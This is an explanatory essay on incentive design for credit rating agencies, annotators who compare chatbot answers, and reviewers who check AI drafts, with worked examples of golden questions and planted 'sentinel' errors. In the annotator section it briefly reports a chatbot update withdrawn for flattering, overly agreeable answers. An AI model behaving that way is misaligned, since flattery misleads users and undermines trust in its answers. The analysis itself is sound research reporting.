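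Bribes are easier to prevent than interests that experts already have. A construction firm that promises the experts a cut of the city's spending must pay them on the whole amount, but it gains only from the extra spending the bribe produces. If honest forecasts would lead the city to spend $80 million, bribery is worthwhile only if the firm makes more than about 27 cents profit per dollar spent. Increasing the experts' budget to $10 million raises this threshold to about 53 cents. A large enough budget can therefore stop bribery completely.

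Giving more business to an agency that rates generously is similar to bribing it. But this costs the issuer almost nothing, because it has to buy ratings from someone anyway, so the argument that bribes are unprofitable is weaker here.

### Paying agencies in the bonds they rate

Listokin and Taibleson's *If You Misrate, Then You Lose* (2010) proposes paying rating agencies partly in the bonds they rate, so that an agency loses money if it overrates a bond. GlobalCapital's *Make the rating agencies put their money behind their ratings* also describes the idea. The effect of paying agencies this way depends on how the principal decides how many bonds to give them.

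If a rating agency receives a fixed number of the bonds it rates, its rating doesn't change what it expects to earn from them. The bonds are worth more if the borrower is safe, so the agency has a reason to seek out safe borrowers but not to grade them accurately. An adviser with a fixed share of a project also has no incentive to estimate the project's value honestly.

The alternative is to convert a fixed fee into bonds at their market price. Suppose a bond will either pay in full or pay nothing, investors believe the agency's forecast, and interest is small enough to ignore. The agency thinks the chance of default is 5% and its fee is $500,000:

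| Reported chance of default | Face value of bonds received | Expected value to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $505,000 | $480,000 |
| 5% | $526,000 | $500,000 |
| 10% | $556,000 | $528,000 |

Overrating the bond now costs the agency about $20,000, because it receives too few bonds for its money. But underrating it earns the agency $28,000, so this isn't a proper scoring rule. In practice, the issuer would probably not hire an agency known for underrating. The larger problem is that a $20,000 loss is too small to deter the agency from overrating to win a $500,000 client. To deter it, the bonds would have to be worth about $12.4 million at the market price, or 25 times its fee, and the agency would have to buy most of them with its own money.

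The agency could also hedge by buying credit default swaps, a form of insurance that pays out if a borrower defaults. Rhee observes that agencies can't afford to insure all the debt they rate, since this costs far more than the fee. At 1% a year, insuring a $1 billion bond would cost $10 million a year, but insuring $500,000 worth would cost only $5,000. The agency could even buy more insurance than it needed to cover its bonds, and so profit from a default that its own rating had made seem unlikely. The principal would have to ban hedging and check the agency's other investments.

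Owning the bonds might also make agencies even slower to downgrade them. Grundfest and Petrova note that investors who already hold a bond would normally prefer that it not be downgraded, because a downgrade can lower its price. The principal could forbid the agency to sell before the bond matures. The agency would then care less about the price, but it might have to wait ten years or more for its money, and the analysts who rated the bond may have left by then.

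Even after ten years, the result may reveal little about how careful the agency was. Suppose it gives its top grade to 100 bonds that each have a 1% chance of default, ten times the chance the grade is supposed to indicate. If the bonds default independently, there is a 37% chance that none of them does. If they default only in a housing crash, which would sink them all and has a 1% chance of happening, the chance of no defaults is 99%. The agency would then nearly always look careful, like the fund manager who sells options that pay out in a crash. If the crash came, an agency that had warned of the danger would lose as much on each bond it held as one that had ignored it.

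### Giving up profits on products that perform badly

Hunt proposes a rule called "disclose or disgorge" for new kinds of financial product. If a type of product performs much worse than its ratings implied, the agency must give up the profits it made from rating that type, unless it disclosed at the time that its ratings were of low quality. Judging the whole type makes it less likely that the agency pays for bad luck with a single bond.

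Like a clawback of a fund manager's bonus, this penalty can take back no more than the agency earned. Suppose an agency knows that it can't rate a new product well, but expects to make $100 million by rating it anyway. If there is a 60% chance that poor performance will come to light, it still expects to keep $40 million. The rule can work if the agency has the option to disclose that its ratings are weak. If it could still earn $30 million after disclosing, it would stay silent at a 60% chance of exposure but disclose at 80%, when it would expect to keep only $20 million by staying silent.

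Forfeiture would be a serious loss for a large agency because the business is so profitable. Grundfest and Petrova report that Moody's ratings business had operating margins above 50% from 2005 to 2007. But agencies could survive it. Rhee warns that if courts instead made them pay for investors' losses, a single judgment could reach a billion dollars or more and cripple a firm that the bond market depends on.

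The rule is harder to apply after a market-wide shock. Agencies say a grade means the same thing for new and old products, so a regulator could compare a new product with corporate bonds of the same grade over the same years. A recession that hurt both would not count against the agency, but a housing crash that hurt mainly the new product would. This seems fair for AAA securities, which should survive all but the most extreme conditions. It is less fair for lower grades, where an honest agency may have judged the risk correctly and been unlucky. The regulator would also have to wait for a shock before it could learn much, and in the meantime the agency would be paying out its profits to shareholders.

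### What regulators did instead

Neither scheme seems to have become law anywhere. Schmid's *Rebuilding the Fallen House of Cards* explains that the United States and the European Union responded to the crisis with more regulation. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier to sue agencies and ordered studies of other ways to pay them. An earlier amendment from Senator Al Franken would have had a government body choose the agency for each securitised product. Congress replaced this with a study, but allowed the SEC to adopt such a system later. According to the Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, two SEC advisory committees were still examining how agencies are paid when the pandemic began in 2020.

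Franken's proposal would have reduced the agency's reason to please the issuer, much as the mayor's deduction cancels the kickback. It wouldn't have rewarded accuracy unless the government body gave more work to agencies with better records. Going back to payment by investors would also have drawbacks. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* models an agency whose effort nobody can observe, and finds that ratings contain fewer errors when investors order them than when the issuer does, but that investors order them too often. Rhee adds that before the crisis some investors wanted inflated ratings, which let them hold riskier bonds with higher returns.

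Rhee would keep payment by issuers and add a contest. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch would each put perhaps 5% of their revenue into a pool, and the agency with the most accurate ratings over the period would win it. Limits on the stakes would keep the contest fair to Fitch, the smallest. Comparing the agencies with each other would cancel out shocks that affect them all equally. But if all three made the same mistake about house prices, one of them would still win. Rhee also points out that shareholders can avoid the risk by owning all three firms. He counts this as an advantage because it makes the scheme cheaper for investors, but these shareholders would have no financial reason to care which agency was the most accurate.

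## Annotators who compare AI answers

AI companies pay *annotators*, raters who label data for training AI, to read a user's request and two chatbot answers to it and pick the better one. The companies buy millions of these judgments and use them to train their models. A bond eventually pays or defaults, but no later event settles which answer was better.

### How a comparison trains a model

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe the usual method. The company first trains a *reward model*, which gives every answer a numerical score. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first is

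1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

If two answers have equal scores, an annotator is equally likely to prefer either one. The chance of preferring the higher-scoring answer is 73% with a one-point lead and 88% with a two-point lead. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible, which is the same as maximising a logarithmic score. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation instead trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

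Careless choices weaken the preferences the model learns. Suppose 90% of careful annotators would prefer the first answer. If annotators flip a coin on a fifth of their comparisons, only 82% of the recorded choices favour it, and the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many datasets.

Companies now also pay people to write what a good answer must contain. 科技迷M (2026) explains in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") that chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much professional work. Hundreds of workers on one project wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria, then passed them to other workers for review.

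### Hourly rates, piece rates and removal

Pay in 2026 depends heavily on who the annotator is. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports offers of up to $400 an hour for attorneys and $120 for software engineers. Mercor, which recruits professionals for this work, says its own average is $111 an hour, compared with $31 for AI trainers generally, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. But the 160 American data workers surveyed for Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* earned a median of $15 an hour, and only 30% were paid while waiting for tasks. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) reports an average below $2 an hour in Brazil.

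Rates also differ between platforms. In December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found that for a typical kind of work open to US residents, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst. Scale AI, which runs the annotation platform Outlier, says its rates depend on skills, location and project details, and that workers see them before accepting a task (The Straits Times, *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*). No reported scheme pays annotators according to how well the trained model performs.

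Arends (2026) explains in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* that Outlier hires independent contractors and pays them per task, whereas outsourcing firms such as Sama employ their workers. Paying per task rewards rushing. If a comparison pays $1 and takes four minutes to do carefully or one minute to do carelessly, a careful annotator earns $15 an hour and a careless one earns $60. An hourly wage removes this reward, but the company then has to check that people are working. Mercor requires time-tracking software, and a spokeswoman said that it had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint.

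Even hourly workers can feel pressure to rush when tasks have a strict time limit. A contractor told the news site bianet that one client had sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that workers weren't paid for tasks that ran over. Contractors interviewed for AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* also described losing pay when they ran over time.

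The main penalty for bad work is losing access to further tasks. Under Outlier's *Community Guidelines*, annotators who break the rules can be removed from tasks or have their accounts disabled. Cook's *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour* reports that Outlier's terms also let it withhold "some or all amounts accrued" after a violation and close accounts without notice. bianet describes contractors who worried that a single poorly rated task could end their work. In April 2026 Scale, which denies wrongdoing, agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time and the misclassification of workers as contractors.

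The threat of removal encourages care only if the work is likely to last. Suppose a project pays a worker $200 a week more than they could earn elsewhere, and careless work adds two percentage points to the weekly chance of removal. Each careless week then costs the worker about $80 in expected future pay if the project has 20 weeks left, but only $8 if it has two. Projects often end abruptly. One worker in 科技迷M's article started on a Mercor project that paused two days later and was cancelled a few days after that, without warning.

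### Sharing the gain among a thousand people

A profit share would give annotators a stake in the result. It works for a single adviser because the adviser's recommendation largely determines the profit. To pay annotators this way, a company would have to measure how much their work added to the trained model's value and divide part of that gain among them.

Suppose 1,000 annotators split 5% of the gain equally, so each gets 0.005%. An annotator whose careful work adds $2,000 of value then receives ten cents. The company keeps $1,900, and the other 999 annotators share $99.90. If the careful work takes effort worth $50, the annotator would need a share of at least 2.5% to be willing to do it. Giving all 1,000 annotators that share would cost 25 times the whole gain.

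Economists call this moral hazard in teams, after a 1982 paper by Bengt Holmström. He proved that if a team divides everything it produces among its members, no way of dividing it gives every member enough reason to work as hard as would be best for the team. Each member bears the whole burden of their own effort but shares the benefit with the others.

Holmström's remedy needs an outsider who can keep the money when the team falls short. Here, the company would pay every annotator a bonus only if the total gain reached a target. In the example, careful work by all 1,000 annotators adds $2 million. If the company can measure this exactly and sets the target at $2 million, a bonus slightly above $50 is enough, because anyone who was careless would lose their own bonus along with everyone else's. But this works only if each annotator expects all the others to be careful.

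The bonus also works badly when the measurement is noisy. Suppose random errors in the measured gain have a standard deviation of $100,000. One annotator's carelessness then lowers the chance of reaching the target by only about 0.8 percentage points, so the bonus has to be about $6,300. The team would still miss the target half the time through bad luck, and the company would pay an average of $3.1 million for work worth $2 million. A target two standard deviations higher would cut the average cost to about $1.05 million, but annotators would then have a 2% chance of a bonus of about $46,000, which is little use to someone who needs a regular income.

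### Why the trained model reveals so little about one person

Even without dilution, the company would need to know what each person contributed. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that this is nearly impossible for large language models. Companies mix each annotator's choices with other people's and often with AI-generated data, then judge the finished model on dozens of measures. The results also arrive after some annotators have left.

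Earlier experiments that Liu, Wang and colleagues cite show that noisier comparisons produce worse models for both text summarisation and dialogue. But these experiments varied the noise across the whole dataset, so a company can learn from them that better annotation is worth paying for, but not who provided it. In the example above, if each measurement had an independent error of $100,000, reliably detecting one person's $2,000 contribution would require training the model about 20,000 times with that person's work and 20,000 times without it.

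The company would also have to choose what to measure. Revenue depends on prices, advertising and competitors' products as well as on answers. User approval is closer to the annotator's work, but people sometimes approve of answers that flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had become too agreeable. OpenAI later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. An annotator paid according to user approval would have a reason to choose a flattering answer over an accurate one.

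The argument is weaker when one contractor supplies all the data for a small model with a clear task, such as sorting images. The company can then test the model and pay the contractor according to its accuracy. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, cite research on such contracts but consider the contracts infeasible for language models because the data is mixed.

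### Paying for each improvement to a shared model

Abernethy and Frongillo proposed a way to avoid dilution in 2011, in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*. Their mechanism extends Hanson's market scoring rule from a single forecast to a whole predictive model. The organiser publishes the current model, and contributors take turns changing it. The organiser then reveals test data and pays each contributor according to how much their change improved the model's predictions on that data.

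Suppose the organiser pays $1,000 for every 0.01 reduction in the model's average error, which starts at 0.50:

| Contributor | Error after the change | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.46 | +$4,000 |
| Second | 0.45 | +$1,000 |
| Third | 0.47 | −$2,000 |

The payments add up to $3,000, the price of the total improvement from 0.50 to 0.47. Each contributor receives the full rate for their own change, however many others take part. A later paper, *A Market Framework for Eliciting Private Data* (Waggoner, Frongillo and Abernethy, 2015), describes a market closer to what annotators do, in which people can sell data instead of writing changes to the model.

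The order of the annotators still affects what each one earns. Suppose two annotators label similar comparisons, and either one's work alone would improve the model by 4 points, while both together would improve it by 5. Whoever comes first is paid for 4 points and the other for 1. *Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) averages each contribution over every possible order, which gives each annotator 2.5 points. But this average can reward copying. If one annotator submits the same work again under another name, that annotator's two accounts get 3 points in total and the other annotator gets 2.

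Averaging also takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 annotators, trying even 1,000 of the possible orders could mean training the model a million times. Researchers have found approximations that need less computation, but an approximation error that is small compared with the whole model's performance can still be large compared with one annotator's contribution.

With comparisons, the hardest part is finding test data. A model that predicts house prices can be tested on actual sales, but a reward model can usually be tested only on other people's choices between answers. Paying annotators for improving its predictions therefore means paying them for making it agree with other annotators.

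### Checking the annotator instead of the model

Both 2025 papers examine how a company can check an annotator's work directly instead of basing pay on the trained model's results. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that an annotator judges a fraction η of the comparisons carefully and picks an answer at random for the rest. The company has to estimate η.

The usual way to check annotators is to have an expert judge some of the same comparisons and count how often they agree. This works well when the better answer is obvious. But suppose 60% of careful people would choose one answer and 40% the other, and the expert has the same 60% chance of choosing the first. A careful annotator will then agree with the expert only 52% of the time, while an annotator who flips a coin will agree 50% of the time.

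Liu, Wang and colleagues propose a *self-consistency* check, in which the annotator sees some comparisons twice without being told. Careful people should usually make the same choice both times, even if others would disagree with it. The table shows roughly how many checks a company would need to tell an annotator who is always careful from one who is careful 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other. It assumes a careful person repeats their choice 99% of the time.

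| Check | Agreement if always careful | Agreement if careful 80% of the time | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, people split 90 to 10 | 82% | 75.6% | 440 |
| Expert, people split 60 to 40 | 52% | 51.6% | 169,000 |
| Same annotator again | 99% | 89.2% | 50 |

Real datasets mix easy and hard comparisons. On three of the four datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, even an ideal expert check would need 100 to 500 comparisons per annotator to reduce the errors to a reasonable level. If an annotator makes 1,000 comparisons a week, a company that checks this many might as well have its experts do the annotation. The fourth dataset needed far fewer checks because most of its preferences were clear.

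Self-consistency checks can miss annotators who follow a simple rule, a case the coin-flip model leaves out. Someone who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent but may not have read either one. A bonus for consistency gives annotators a reason to adopt such a rule, so the check is better at catching tired annotators who answer at random than at catching people who are trying to beat it.

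### A bonus for passing a test

A *golden question* is a task to which the company already knows the answer. The company mixes these questions in with the ordinary ones, which was common practice on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. (Amazon was due to close it on September 30, 2026, as Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, reports.)

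Liu, Cai and colleagues study a simple contract based on golden questions:

1. The company offers a base payment and a bonus.
2. The annotator chooses how much care to take, knowing that more care means more effort.
3. The company estimates that level of care from the answers to n golden questions, choosing the level that makes those answers most likely.
4. It pays the bonus if the estimate is above a pass mark.

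If the company could see how carefully annotators work, it would pay them a fixed amount for the right level of care. When the company relies on a test instead, a careful annotator sometimes fails through bad luck. Most people dislike that risk, so the company has to offer more money to make the job worthwhile. The extra cost depends on how much luck affects the bonus.

If an annotator's level of care stays fixed above the pass mark, the chance of failing through bad luck falls exponentially with the number of golden questions. But a strategic annotator takes less care when more questions make the test more precise, because a smaller margin above the pass mark is then enough to be fairly safe.

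Let z be this margin, measured in standard deviations of the test result. One more unit of care raises the chance of passing by an amount proportional to √n × φ(z), where φ is the height of the bell curve. The annotator stops when the extra chance of a bonus is no longer worth the extra effort, so φ(z) falls in proportion to 1/√n. Because the bell curve drops so steeply, this requires z to grow only like √(log n). The chance of failing is approximately φ(z)/z, and therefore shrinks like

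1/√(n log n).

Suppose the pass mark is 85% correct, the bonus is $50, and one more percentage point of accuracy costs the annotator $1 of effort. Treating the luck in each answer as constant, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, gives:

| Golden questions | Accuracy a strategic annotator aims for | Chance of failing | Chance of failing if accuracy stays at 90.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
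| 100 | 90.8% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 400 | 88.4% | 1.1% | 0.005% |
| 1,600 | 86.9% | 0.5% | almost zero |

Quadrupling the number of questions cuts the chance of failing by only slightly more than half. The company can raise the pass mark to keep accuracy at 90.8%, but the chance of failing still falls at this slow rate. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that no other pass-or-fail test can guarantee a faster rate.

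A company can do better by paying a little for each correct golden answer than by offering one large bonus. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that the extra cost of paying per answer shrinks like 1/n, and that no contract can improve on that rate. Liu, Cai and colleagues still see an advantage in the bonus, because a pass mark gives the company clearer control over how much care people take. Neither rate matters for annotators who don't mind risk, since payments that depend on the test result can achieve the ideal outcome with any number of questions, but people who earn $15 an hour seem unlikely to be indifferent to risk.

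### Choosing the golden questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two criteria for golden questions from their model. The questions should have answers that are almost certain, because otherwise a wrong answer is weak evidence that the annotator was careless. They should also look like ordinary questions, or annotators will be careful only on the golden ones.

Liu, Cai and colleagues find such questions by running an existing reward model over the comparisons and selecting those where it is most confident. Human experts can then remove any bad ones. On most of the six datasets they tested, the model's choice matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time for the most confident tenth of comparisons. This makes golden questions cheap to produce, but the reward model was trained on earlier annotators' choices. If it learned a bias from them, such as preferring longer answers, and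 is confident in the resulting choices, the test will penalise annotators who don't share that bias.

They recommend a few dozen to 100 golden questions, partly because annotators can collude to cheat on a small set. A company that includes 100 golden questions in a week's 1,000 comparisons spends a tenth of that week's annotation budget on questions it already has answers to.

Liu, Cai and colleagues tried the method on 90 annotators recruited through Prolific, a platform that finds people for online studies. Each annotator chose the safer answer in nine comparisons, two of which were golden. Anyone who got both golden questions right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like the others. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys. The table shows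 accuracy on the other seven comparisons:

| Type of golden question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Tells people which answer to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

People who passed were more accurate in both groups, and the gap was larger for the questions that looked ordinary, as the second criterion predicts. But the two gaps differ by only about 4 points, and with 45 people in each group and seven questions per person, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 5.

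The experiment also doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everybody was offered one. Two questions are a weak test, since someone who flips a coin on each passes a quarter of the time, and someone who gets 92% of questions right fails about 15% of the time.

### Comparisons without a right answer

All seven ordinary comparisons in the experiment had fairly clear answers too. Many real comparisons don't, because competent people want different things from a reply. One person may prefer a short reply to a medical question and another a thorough one, even if both have read the two replies carefully. A golden question can't reward either of them for reporting their preference honestly, because there is no known answer to compare it with.

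The two criteria also conflict. If golden questions always have obvious answers, an annotator who sees a difficult comparison can be fairly sure it isn't golden. Suppose 300 of a week's 1,000 comparisons are obvious and 700 are close. Someone who judges the 300 carefully and flips a coin on the 700 will pass the test and finish much sooner. In the experiment, a reward model gave the correct answer to each golden question a probability above 99.99%, so people earned the bonus for choices that could add almost nothing to such a model's training.

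Letting annotators skip questions encourages them to admit when they are unsure. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2016) proposes a bonus based on "golden" questions, for which the company has already marked a correct answer. The bonus grows with each correct answer, stays the same when the annotator skips, and falls to zero after any wrong answer. If a correct answer multiplies the bonus by 1.25, answering raises the expected bonus only when the annotator is more than 80% sure, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The company also learns from the skips which comparisons people find difficult. But an annotator may be completely sure which answer they prefer and still not know which one the company has marked as correct.

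The company could use the majority's choice as the golden answer to a contested question. If 60% of people prefer the first answer, an annotator who prefers the second is most likely to earn a bonus by choosing the first. If everyone does this, the company records unanimous support for the first answer and trains its reward model on data that leave out the other 40%'s preference.

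## Reviewers who check work an AI has drafted

Many annotators now start from an answer that an AI has proposed. For example, an AI may draw a box around each pedestrian in a photograph, and a person then accepts or moves each box. Lawyers check AI drafts in much the same way. Unlike many comparisons between chatbot replies, these tasks often have a right answer, so a company can pay reviewers for correct final answers. But a reviewer who accepts everything will be right whenever the AI is, so if the AI is rarely wrong, the reviewer can earn nearly full pay without checking anything.

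As an AI improves, each check is less likely to find an error, so the company has to offer reviewers more money to make checking worthwhile. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, called this the *human–AI contracting paradox* in 2025. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a company may then rationally delay adopting better AI, accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert, even if careful people working with the better AI would give the best results.

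### Why a better AI makes care more expensive

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove general versions of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. Let p be the probability that the AI's answer is wrong, and let e be the reviewer's effort, between 0 and 1. In the simplest version of their model, e is also the chance that the reviewer catches and corrects an error, and the reviewer dislikes the effort as much as losing e²/2 in pay. The final answer is then right with probability 1 − p(1 − e).

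If the company pays R for each correct answer, the reviewer's expected pay minus the cost of effort is

R[1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2.

A little more effort raises expected pay at a rate of Rp and raises the cost at a rate of e, so the reviewer chooses e = Rp. To get an effort of 0.5, the company must therefore pay 0.5/p for each correct answer:

| AI error rate | Pay per correct answer | Expected pay with effort of 0.5 | Expected pay with no effort |
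|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 4.50 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 49.50 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 499.50 |

In every row, the effort costs the reviewer 0.125 and raises expected pay by 0.25. The company pays the rest for answers the AI got right by itself.

Yin and colleagues prove that, for a risk-neutral reviewer, the expected payment under any rule that pays a fixed amount per correct answer must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Spot checks don't help, because a company that checks one answer in ten has to pay ten times as much for each correct one it finds. Golden questions fail for the same reason if the AI's suggestions on them are as reliable as usual.

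Yin and colleagues' second theorem covers any rule that bases pay only on which final answers were correct and never reduces it for more correct answers, including bonuses that rise steeply with accuracy. Under any such rule, a risk-neutral reviewer's expected payment must still grow at least in proportion to log(1/p) as the error rate p falls. This growth has no limit, but it is much slower than growth in proportion to 1/p. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% multiplies 1/p by 100 but only doubles log(1/p).

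The proof of the second theorem assumes that one payment rule has to keep people working at every error rate. A company that knows p can pay less by judging work in large batches. Suppose the AI's error rate is 1% and the company pays about 82 for a batch of 100 tasks if every final answer is right, and nothing otherwise. An effort of 0.5 raises the chance of a perfect batch from 37% to 61%, which is just enough to make that effort the reviewer's best choice. The expected cost falls from 49.75 to about 0.50 per task. However, the company has to check every answer in the batch. At an error rate of 0.01% it would need batches of about 10,000, and a company that can check that many answers has little need for the reviewer.

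### When the AI improves and the pay doesn't

If the company leaves the pay unchanged, a better AI can lead to worse final answers. With a payment of 2.5 per correct answer, the model gives:

| AI error rate | Reviewer's effort | Errors in the final answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 30% | 0.75 | 7.5% |
| 20% | 0.50 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.25 | 7.5% |
| 1% | 0.025 | 1% |

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* gave early evidence that this can happen, from an experiment with professional recruiters. Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters for an hour at their usual rates, which averaged about $40, and added a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 job applications and decided whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked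 without AI. The others received AI recommendations that were right 100%, about 85% or about 75% of the time, and they knew which kind they had.

Recruiters did better on average with any of the three AIs than with none. But those with the 75% AI were more accurate than those with the 85% AI, and they spent longer on each application. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of this advantage. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, but not for the plain decision to interview or reject. The two AIs also used different algorithms, so the kinds of mistakes they made may have mattered as well as the number.

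Reviewers can also trust an AI too little. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists who performed about as well with an AI tool as without it, although the tool alone did better than roughly three quarters of them. They gave its predictions too little weight. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people responded too little to the AI's predictions but also made less effort when the AI was confident.

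A reviewer's effort depends on how often they think the AI is wrong, which may differ from its actual error rate. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model workers who use the effort they save on one project to take on others. If the workers judge the AI correctly, a better AI always increases the total value of their work. If they overestimate the AI, they cut their effort so far that a better AI can reduce that total.

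Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested how overtrust affects AI reviewers. The reviewer checked short briefs that another AI had written from company filings. When told that the drafts had errors a tenth as often as they really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. People may respond differently.

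### Planting errors and paying for corrections

Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for catching planted errors. In a *sentinel task*, the company shows the reviewer an AI suggestion it knows is wrong and pays a bonus if the reviewer corrects it. The company mixes these tasks at random with ordinary ones.

Suppose 5% of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is 10. A reviewer who puts effort e into every task expects a bonus of 0.05 × 10 × e = 0.5e per task, and the effort costs the reviewer e²/2. The reviewer does best by choosing an effort of 0.5, and the company then expects to pay 0.25 per task. The AI's error rate doesn't appear in the calculation, so the bonus works equally well whether the AI is wrong 20% or 0.01% of the time.

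When a task has only two possible answers, a reviewer can exploit this bonus by reversing every suggestion without looking at it. This corrects every planted error and earns the reviewer an average of 0.5 per task, twice as much as an honest reviewer. The model doesn't include this strategy because its reviewers can only accept a suggestion or correct a real error. To prevent it, the company can also mix in tasks where it knows the AI is right and pay reviewers for leaving the answer alone. In this example, a bonus of 8 on another 5% of tasks is enough. That raises the expected cost to 0.65 per task, which still doesn't depend on p.

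Sentinels keep the cost of motivating reviewers steady as the AI's errors become rarer, but the cost per real error caught still rises. Under the original bonus, reviewers catch half of the AI's errors at a cost of 0.25 per task. Each error caught therefore costs about 50 if the AI is wrong 1% of the time, and about 5,000 if it is wrong 0.01% of the time.

### Making planted errors hard to recognise

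Like golden questions, sentinels have to look like ordinary tasks. Reviewers' effort on an ordinary task depends on how likely they think it is to be a sentinel. If careful reading of the screen lowers their estimate from 5% to 4%, that effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If reviewers can always tell the difference, their effort on ordinary tasks falls to zero, and the company pays for corrections to errors it made itself.

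Yin and colleagues suggest two sources of planted errors. The company can reuse real AI mistakes that people have corrected. These look natural, but they are limited in number and include only mistakes that somebody noticed. If a new version of the AI makes different mistakes, the old ones may become easy to recognise. The company can also alter correct suggestions, for example by moving a box or changing a word. This produces as many planted errors as it needs, but reviewers may learn to recognise the alterations.

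Planted errors should take as much checking to find as real ones, but they can be easier to correct. Most of the work in proofreading is reading carefully enough to notice a mistake, so an error that is easy to correct can still test whether the reviewer did that work. Suitable errors are harder to plant in numerical answers, because a careful reviewer may reasonably accept a small change to a figure, while even a careless one will notice a large change.

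In live work, the company must also stop a planted error from reaching anyone who might act on it. This is easy when people are labelling a dataset, because the company can discard the sentinel answers. A hospital that shows a radiologist a false reading of a real patient's scan takes a much greater risk.

Yin and colleagues used simulated reviewers and real datasets to compare their sentinel method with three others that paid for accuracy. In the simulations, a company estimated a statistic by combining AI predictions with a limited number of human reviews, and payments were high enough to produce an effort of 0.8. The sentinel method needed about 80% less money to reach an equally precise estimate on a survey of American opinion after the 2020 election, and about 70% less on a dataset about protein structure.

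The method also gave more precise estimates than the others when reviewers thought an ordinary task was only 80% as likely to be a sentinel as it really was, and when they put in only a quarter to three quarters of the effort the company expected. These reviewers otherwise behaved as assumed in the model, so the savings are what the theory predicts and don't show whether people would respond to the bonus. The method also chose which tasks to send for review, favouring those with the largest expected errors in the AI's predictions.

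Yin and colleagues find that, for a fixed rate of sentinels, the company should spend as much on bonuses as on base pay. The bonus of 10 in the example above is therefore the right size if base pay is 0.25 per task.

### Paying people to answer for themselves

A simpler idea is to pay people extra for working out the answer without the AI. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) consider a person who can either accept the AI's answer or solve the task alone. If a correct answer pays 6 pence and solving the task takes effort worth 1 penny, the person should accept the AI's answer unless the AI is more than 17 percentage points less likely to be right than they are. Someone who would be right 80% of the time would therefore accept an AI that is right 64% of the time. A bonus of 1.25 pence for solving the task correctly alone would remove this bias, because that person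 would expect to earn an extra penny, which offsets the effort.

They tested bonuses of this kind on 180 people in three groups of 60. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, then either accepted the answer or chose from 16 categories themselves. The first group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. The second earned 3 pence for every correct answer, plus another 3 pence if they had chosen it themselves. The third also earned 3 pence, plus another 6 pence if they had chosen the answer themselves and the AI wasn't confident. Everyone could earn at most £1.80.

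| | No bonus | Same bonus on every photograph | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to answer, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs classified | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people far less likely to accept the AI's answer. But when every photograph carried the same bonus, many people rejected the AI's answer and then entered the same answer themselves. Some will have looked carefully and agreed with the AI, but others said they did it to collect the bonus. The company can't see who has thought independently, so it also pays people who only made extra clicks. A sentinel scheme pays no bonus for copying the AI.

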